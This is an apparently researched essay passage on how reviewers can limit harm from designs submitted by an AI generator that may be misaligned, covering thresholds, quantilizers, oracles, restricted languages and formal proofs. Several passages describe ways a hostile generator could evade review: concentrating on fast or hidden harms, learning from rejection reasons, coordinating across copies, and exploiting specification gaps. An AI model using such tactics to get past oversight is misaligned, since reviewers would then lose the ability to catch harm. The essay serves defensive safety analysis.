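An approved design still has to cause its harm before people notice and step in. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines a plan to kill people one at a time. An AI that acted for itself could start carrying it out, but an AI that only gives advice would gain nothing by proposing it. Even if the wording hid the plan's purpose, people would become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop.

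Armstrong concluded from this that when people can interrupt plans, the only ones that succeed are those that people can't stop once they have begun, or won't want to stop until it is too late. Being able to interrupt plans therefore protects people from slow and obvious harms, but a generator that foresees interruption will concentrate on harms that are fast or hard to notice.

Ordinary maintenance can also remove a flaw. If changes to a program have a 10% chance each month of accidentally disabling the flaw, the flaw has an 8% chance of surviving for two years. A flaw that acts early faces less of this risk, but it may show up in testing. A more capable generator might design a flaw that is harder to disable by accident, but it would still have to guess what changes future maintainers will make.

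The generator would also have to guess many other things. If the harm depends on five independent events that each have an 80% chance of happening, it occurs about a third of the time. An AI that wants one particular outcome has to predict far more than an AI that would accept almost any large failure. This limit weakens as AI systems get better at forecasting, though probably not by much for outcomes that depend on accidents or on the choices of many people.

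The generator can avoid most of this forecasting if people keep asking it for help, because it can then respond to surprises as they happen. Armstrong pointed out that nearly any plan works better if the AI that wrote it is in charge, so a planner will tend to favor plans that bring people back for more advice. Segerie and Gédéon's rule that a finished artifact should not learn anything further blocks one way of handling surprises later, but people could still bring the artifact back to the generator for repairs.

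One of Armstrong's readers proposed limiting what the AI knows. A theorem-proving AI would know only a set of axioms, the statement to prove, its own code and an idealised computer, and people would reset it after each problem. The reader argued that even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out what our world is like from this, because countless different worlds would be consistent with those facts.

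Another reader replied that such a system could discover only abstract mathematics. This reader thought that adding physics would make it useful for engineering, and that it could become very dangerous once it had enough information about the Earth and people. Lacking such information limits an AI at any level of intelligence. But today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they already contain a good deal of information about how people check things.

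### Feedback and memory

Reviewers often return a rejected design for revision, and what they tell the generator strongly affects its search. If 1% of dangerous candidates pass, a yes or no alone gives the generator only 0.08 bits of information on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Written reasons for a rejection can give it far more.

Suppose the reasons for each rejection let the generator double its chance of success with each revision, from 1% to 2%, then 4%, and so on. Within six submissions it would have a 51% chance of succeeding, compared with 6% if it learned nothing. But to reach the sixth submission it would have to get through five rejections, and if each carried a 5% risk of exposing it, the chance of exposure by then would be 23%. Withholding the reasons would also hinder honest designers, who need them to improve their work.

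Tests can become less reliable with repeated use even if nobody means to exploit them, as happened when Hu and Tang's models kept using the same few questions to make choices. If reviewers apply the same few tests to every resubmission, the results will probably make the design look better than it is.

Many copies of a model may work at the same time, each starting without any memory of the others, which makes some plans much harder. Suppose a generator's goal is to submit exactly one flawed design across 1,000 separate runs. It can't tell in any run whether another has already submitted one, so its best strategy is to submit a flawed design with probability 1 in 1,000 in each run. This produces no flawed submissions 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Even this strategy requires knowing roughly how many runs there are. A generator without memory also can't count past inspections,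 so it can't wait for them to run out.

Keeping runs separate would also hinder a harmful design made of two parts that look innocent on their own. If there were 100 equally sensible ways to divide the design, two runs choosing at random would match 1% of the time. But copies of one model may reason so similarly that they make the same choice without communicating. Separation is therefore likely to be a better safeguard when the parts come from different models.

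## Can reviewers narrow the choice by setting rules or demanding proofs?

Reviewers can limit a generator's search before it begins. They can announce a minimum standard, take candidates from a source they trust more, restrict the language the generator writes in, or refuse any design without a mathematical proof.

### A minimum standard

Economists call a person who delegates a search the *principal* and the person who does the searching the *agent*. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies how much a principal loses when the agent wants something different. In its model, the agent draws *n* candidates at random and offers one. The principal never sees the others and can only accept or reject the offer. If the principal rejects it, both sides get nothing. A regulator ruling on a merger is in a similar position, because the companies may have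 considered several other ways to merge.

They proved that the principal can always secure at least half of what she would expect to get by examining all *n* candidates herself and taking the best. She only has to announce a threshold in advance and accept any candidate worth more. This works however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers, even if she doesn't know what those interests are, but she needs to know roughly how many candidates the agent will consider.

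Suppose the agent draws two candidates, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The better of the two is worth 0.67 on average. An agent who wanted the worst for the principal would offer the lower one, worth 0.33 on average. Now suppose the principal accepts only values above 0.5:

- A quarter of the time, neither candidate is above 0.5, and she gets nothing.
- Half the time, exactly one is, and it is worth 0.75 on average.
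- A quarter of the time, both are, and the agent offers the lower one, worth 0.67 on average.

Her average is then about 0.54, even though the agent always offers the worst candidate she would accept.

The general proof sets the threshold, θ, so that the best of the *n* candidates is worth more than θ exactly half the time. A principal who searched for herself could not expect more than θ plus the total amount by which candidates exceed it:

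E[best] ≤ θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]

Here *xᵢ* is the value of candidate *i*, and (xᵢ − θ)⁺ is its excess over θ, or zero if it has none. Under the threshold rule, some candidate clears θ half the time, and the principal then gets at least θ, which gives her at least θ/2 on average. When only one candidate clears θ, the agent has nothing else acceptable to offer, so she also gets that candidate's excess. For any given candidate, the chance that none of the others clears θ is at least one half, so on average she gets at least half of the total excess. Together, these two amounts come to at least half of E[best].

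In the two-draw example, this θ is 0.71, and the principal gets at least 0.42, or 63% of the best possible average. The lower threshold of 0.5 does better in this example, but the proof needs a rule that works for every distribution.

No rule can guarantee the principal much more than half of what she would average by searching herself. Suppose nearly every candidate is worth 1 to her, but one search in 1,000 also turns up a candidate worth 1,000, which the agent dislikes. If she searched herself, she would average about 2. If she accepts ordinary candidates, the agent always offers one and she gets 1. If she accepts only the rare kind, she gets 1,000 once in 1,000 searches, which also averages 1. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that the guarantee rises to 63% if a candidate's value to the agent is unrelated to its value to the principal.

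A larger search usually helps the principal when she can see what she is getting. If the agent draws 100 values uniformly between 0 and 1, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is above 0.95. By accepting only values above 0.95, the principal therefore gets at least 0.94 on average, compared with 0.99 if she always got the best draw. Without a threshold, a hostile agent would offer the worst draw, which averages about 0.01.

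These results assume that the principal can see the true value of the offer. Suppose that one candidate in ten has a hidden flaw that makes its true value −10, and that the agent prefers flawed candidates. About five of the 100 draws clear the 0.95 threshold, and there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is flawed. The principal's true average falls to about −3.4, so she would do better to reject everything. A worse flaw would lower the average further, without limit. A threshold on visible quality is a good defence against a generator that is lazy or biased in ways reviewers can measure, but it provides no guarantee against dangers they can't see.

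### Rejecting good offers on purpose

A threshold can be worth setting higher than the principal's real standard. The economists Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, analysed a principal who can verify the project an agent chooses but doesn't know what else was available. Their original question concerned mergers. Suppose a regulator cares about the total benefit to firms and consumers, and a firm has two possible mergers:

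| Merger | Gain to the firm | Gain to consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 |

If the regulator approves anything with a positive total, the firm proposes A. If the regulator approves only mergers that benefit consumers, the firm has to propose B, and the total is higher. But under the stricter rule, a firm that could only carry out A would have to abandon a merger worth 8.

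Armstrong and Vickers proved that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the best rule forbids some good projects. Under that rule, a borderline project is worth exactly as much to the principal as the agent's alternative proposal would be on average. The rule is stricter for projects the agent likes more, and under fairly mild conditions it permits a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from.

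This gives reviewers a second reason for the strictness that Leike recommended. The first is that an AI can keep writing new proposals. In Armstrong and Vickers's model, strictness can also make the agent offer a better project that it already had. But the model assumes that the principal knows as much as the agent about the chosen project and can see how much the agent gains from it. People who suspect an AI of hidden aims usually can't see what it gains.

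The guarantees become much weaker if the agent has to decide on each option as it appears. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two rounds. The first option is always worth 3 to the agent, and is worth 8 to the principal a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The second option is always worth 4 to the principal, and is worth 16 to the agent a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise.

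If the principal chose for herself, she would take the 8 if it appeared and otherwise wait for the 4, for an average of 5. If she accepts everything, the agent always waits for round two in the hope of getting 16, and she gets 4. Her best rule is to accept only the 8 in round one and only the option worth 2 to the agent in round two. This rules out the 16, so the agent offers the 8 when it appears, and her average rises to 4.25.

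With *n* rounds, the share that the principal can secure may shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. Hiding the agent's preferences weakens the guarantee in this version, though it doesn't affect the guarantee of one half when the agent can look through all the candidates first. An AI that writes programs can usually keep its earlier drafts, so Kleinberg and Kleinberg's version fits it better. The weaker guarantee applies to advice about opportunities that expire, such as trades.

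### Drawing from a trusted source

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how strongly an AI can select for high scores. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from a top fraction instead of always taking the highest. The main result, according to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), is that actions picked from the top 10% cause at most 10 times as much harm on average as actions drawn from the trusted distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

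The harm is limited because picking from the top 1% makes those actions 100 times as likely as before and rules out the rest. If the trusted distribution produces action *a* with probability γ(a), the quantilizer produces it with probability at most γ(a)/*q*. Average harm is the sum of each action's harm weighted by its probability, so it is at most 1/*q* times the original. This calculation doesn't use the scores, so the limit holds even if they are badly wrong.

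The bound would hold even if the scores came from an AI that wanted to cause harm. Suppose trusted engineers produce a dangerous design by accident 1 time in 10,000, and a review misses 1% of those. Then one in a million of their designs is both dangerous and able to pass. If *q* is 1%, such designs can make up at most 1 in 10,000 of the quantilizer's picks, even if a hostile AI gives them its highest scores. If the same AI could submit any design, it would submit a dangerous one that passes whenever it could find one.

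A simpler method has the same limit. People could draw 100 designs from the trusted source and keep the one the AI scores highest. Choosing the best of *n* makes any output at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single draw, so no kind of harm would become more than 100 times as likely.

The limit disappears if the generator controls the sampling. A misaligned generator asked to imitate careful engineers could make dangerous designs as common as it liked among its candidates, and a limit of 100 times that unknown share wouldn't protect anyone. If it also did the random picking, it could submit the design it wanted and claim it was picked at random. Reviewers who saw only the finished design couldn't tell. For the limit to hold, the candidates have to come from people or from a weaker system that the reviewers have reason to trust, and the random choice has to happen where the generator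 can't influence it, which leaves the untrusted AI only the job of scoring the candidates.

This arrangement can't produce anything that the trusted source would never have produced. If the quality of the engineers' designs follows a bell curve, picking from the top 1% gives designs about 2.7 standard deviations better than average, which may be a large improvement in a routine job. But if only one in a million of their designs would work, *q* would have to be about one in a million to pick a working design reliably, and the limit on harm would then allow a millionfold increase.

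MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the increases multiply. If a harm takes ten steps in a row, and a trusted person would take each step 10% of the time, that person would complete all ten once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer that picked each step separately from the top 10% would complete them every time if each harmful step scored highest. Reviewers would avoid this by applying the limit once to the whole plan, but the trusted source would then have to supply whole plans.

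Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee against unknown harms for the same limit on selection. *When to use quantilization* explains that more aggressive methods fail because an AI that always settles on one action could settle on the one with all the hidden harm. It also describes a case where quantilizers fail. Trusted people might do much of their good through actions whose benefits nobody thought to score, and a quantilizer might never pick those actions. If unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, the only safe choice is to copy the trusted distribution exactly.

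### A short list of answers

Another way to limit selection is to let an AI choose only from a list. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke examined this idea for *oracles*, which are AIs that can only answer questions. (This is Stuart Armstrong, the author of *Tools versus agents*, not the economist.) Isolating an oracle is not enough, because a misaligned one can still affect the world through its answers. Armstrong made this argument in 2012 with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats it. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore restrict an oracle to answers that people already believe are safe. In the extreme case, it could only answer yes or no.

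The protection again depends on who writes the list. Suppose people fill it with 32 designs from the trusted engineers, and 1 in 10,000 of those engineers' designs is dangerous. The chance that the list contains a dangerous design is at most 0.32%, and an AI that picks from it can't raise that chance. A list of 100 designs would raise the risk at most a hundredfold, the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* at 1%. If the generator writes the list, letting people choose from it doesn't protect them, because the generator can make all 32 designs dangerous in the same hidden way.

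Answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 messages, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They would have checked the 32 possible first halves and the 32 possible second halves, but none of the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can judge and reward the first oracle's half, and shut that oracle down, before they ask the second.

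The paper's other design lets an oracle give long answers but removes its incentive to manipulate readers. Occasionally, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system scores it against what later happens. The rest of the time, the system gives the oracle no reward and shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. An oracle that optimizes only for reward should then write its answers as if nobody will read them.

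Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. It learned to predict exactly what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast, but its forecasts were wrong when people saw them, because a published forecast changed the company's profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6.

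This second design works only if the oracle wants nothing except its reward. A misaligned generator may want something else, such as a particular effect on the people who read its answers. A short list limits what a single answer can do regardless of what the AI wants, so it is the better safeguard when the AI's aims are unknown, but it allows far fewer kinds of answer.

### Restricted languages

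Most useful programs are too varied to choose from a list, but reviewers can restrict how the code is written, as a reader of *Constructability* suggested. Engineers already do this for programs whose failure could kill people. In *The Power of 10* (2006), Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory set out ten rules for such code in the C programming language. Every loop must have a fixed limit on how many times it can repeat, functions may not call themselves, and no function should be longer than a printed page. Programs that follow the rules are easier for people and automatic tools to analyse.

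These rules remove some of the places where a generator could hide a flaw, but they don't guarantee that the rest is correct. Mehta and colleagues' network for finding greatest common divisors would satisfy the rule about loops, since it repeats its step exactly 1,000 times. That limit also makes it fail on larger numbers.

Restricting the information a program can access may be more effective. A program that can't read the date can't wait for a particular day, and one without network access can't receive a signal over the network to trigger harmful behavior. In the fire-alarm example, the dangerous rule kept the alarm silent whenever the building's power was off. If the language for writing alarm rules had no way to refer to the power supply, the AI couldn't have written that rule.

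Some legitimate designs also need the information that a restriction withholds. A fire alarm might have a good reason to check the power, such as saving its battery. People therefore have to decide what each job needs, which is easier for a fire alarm than for a program that manages an electricity grid. Restrictions also don't prevent harms that a program can cause through its permitted outputs.

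### Proofs from an untrusted author

Reviewers don't have to trust an author whose work they can check completely. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula described a way for a computer to safely run programs from strangers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only their own part of the memory. The stranger sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program what must be proved, then checks each step of the proof. This check is quick and mechanical, even if the proof was hard to find.

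A program that breaks the policy can't have a valid proof that it obeys, so a generator gains nothing by choosing from 100 such programs instead of having just one. Altering the program after the proof is written doesn't help either, because the proof will either no longer match the program or still show that the altered program obeys the policy. To get a dangerous program accepted, a hostile generator would need to find a mistake in the checker or in the computer that runs it, or a harm that the policy doesn't forbid.

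Looking for a harm that the rules allow is probably the easiest of these. Suppose a generator has 100 dangerous candidates, each with an independent 1% chance of passing review. If reviewers require proof that a design obeys a certain rule, and 90 of the candidates break it, only ten are left, and the chance that at least one passes falls from 63% to about 10%. But if the generator can make another 90 that obey the rule, the chance returns to 63%.

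Even a simple property is easy to state wrongly. Someone who wants a program to sort a list might ask for a proof that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The proof must also show that the output contains the same items as the input, the same number of times. An honest author wouldn't submit a program that returns an empty list, but an automatic search might, just as AlphaEvolve exploited checkers that tested a condition at only some points.

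Experts have made subtler versions of this mistake. Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset counters that must never repeat and let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The earlier proofs were correct, and the key stayed secret throughout, but the researchers had not set out to prove anything about the key's installation.

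### Proofs about the world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to the effects of powerful AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people could let an AI find a program and a proof that the program meets their requirements. They wouldn't need to trust the AI, or even understand how it found the proof, because a simple program could check the proof.

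*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely.

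Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols and not the physical world, so it is informative only if people can model the world accurately enough. Dickson argued that the most serious threats from AI involve systems far too complex to model that accurately, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. For example, a proof that a new molecule is harmless would need a reliable model of everything it might do in a human body.

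A proof that a program keeps its secrets can be valid and still not protect them on a real processor, if the processor doesn't behave as the proof assumes. Programmers long assumed that an instruction a processor started and then cancelled would leave no trace. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that reads secrets from the traces such instructions leave.

Dickson's objections are strong against proofs that an AI will have only good effects, but weaker against proofs about software, because engineers build the machine to follow a mathematical description and can usually rely on it to do so. They can rely on it somewhat less when a misaligned AI writes the software, because the AI can look for places where the machine differs from the description. But if reviewers required a proof, the AI would have to find such a place, which may be much harder than hiding an ordinary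 flaw in a program.

People used to see writing proofs as the main obstacle, and AI is quickly removing it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on thousands of formal specifications, each requiring a program and a proof that the program met the specification. The models, which are now more than a year old, succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, while Lean usually requires the author to supply more of the proof.

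Writing the specification is a separate skill. In *VERINA*, another 2025 test, the best model got the specification right, neither too loose nor too strict, on only about half of the tasks. Newer models are surely better at this as well, but people can't safely leave the job to a generator they don't trust, because it can leave the same gap in both the specification and the program.

### A property that people can state exactly

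In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns logical formulas with *n* variables, each either true or false. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the question is how long it takes to find out whether some choice of values makes a whole formula true. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time must grow exponentially with *n* even for 3-SAT, the version of the problem in which formulas are built from groups of three variables.

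Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than that. It also counts how many choices make the formula true, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model discovered the method, and the result has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI published its own refutation, also with a Lean proof.

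This is an ideal case for checking an untrusted author's work. "True", "formula" and "number of steps" all have exact definitions, and the theorem doesn't depend on who will use it or what the world is like. Even a deceptive model could not have gotten Lean to accept a proof of a false statement unless it had found a bug in Lean.

Someone still has to check what the formal statement of a theorem means, though this can take much less work than reading the proof (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a set of proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026, with a file that lists twelve main theorems and the axioms each one uses. To check the translation into Lean, a reader has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The list of axioms matters because an author could otherwise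 assume the conclusion as an extra axiom and "prove" it in one line.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the one in OpenAI's paper. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but anyone who relied on the stronger limit would be relying on the written argument, not the computer's check.

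Anthropic's version has a similar gap between the written argument and the formal one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Copies of the models that wrote the Lean proof had also reviewed it. Lean checked the formal theorem, so this doesn't weaken it. But if the printed paper contained a claim that the formal proof left out, the readers most likely to notice would be copies of the AI that wrote it.

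Szeider also calculated when OpenAI's method starts to differ from trying every possibility. The version that achieves the paper's main limit differs only for formulas with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the groups that make up a formula). That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so on any formula that fits into a computer, the method tries every possibility.

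None of this counts against the refutation, which concerns how running time grows as inputs get larger without limit. But suppose a company wanted faster scheduling software and asked for a program with a proof that it beats exponential time. OpenAI's method would fully meet that request without making the company's scheduling any faster. The mistake would be in the company's specification, so checking the proof would not reveal it.

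### "This plan is safe"

A company could correct that specification by adding a time limit for formulas of the size it uses. Nobody knows how to write a comparable correction for "this plan is safe". Someone would first have to define harm and decide whose harm counts, over how many years, and how much risk is acceptable. They would then need a model of how people, markets and other AI systems will respond to the plan. Thoughtful people can disagree about each of these, and a generator could exploit a gap in any of them.

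Having the generator help write the definitions would be faster, but it would also let the generator influence what reviewers overlook. Before relying on a proof, reviewers could test themselves against the threshold rule's requirement. If they can't recognise a harmful result when shown one, they probably can't write a specification that excludes it.

Proofs of narrower properties are more promising. Reviewers of insulin pump software could demand a proof that it never orders more than a certain dose in an hour. They would then not have to search thousands of lines of code for a hidden overdose, whoever or whatever wrote the program. A doctor would still have to choose the limit, and an engineer would have to make sure that the pump delivers only what the program orders. The program could still harm a patient by ordering too little insulin.
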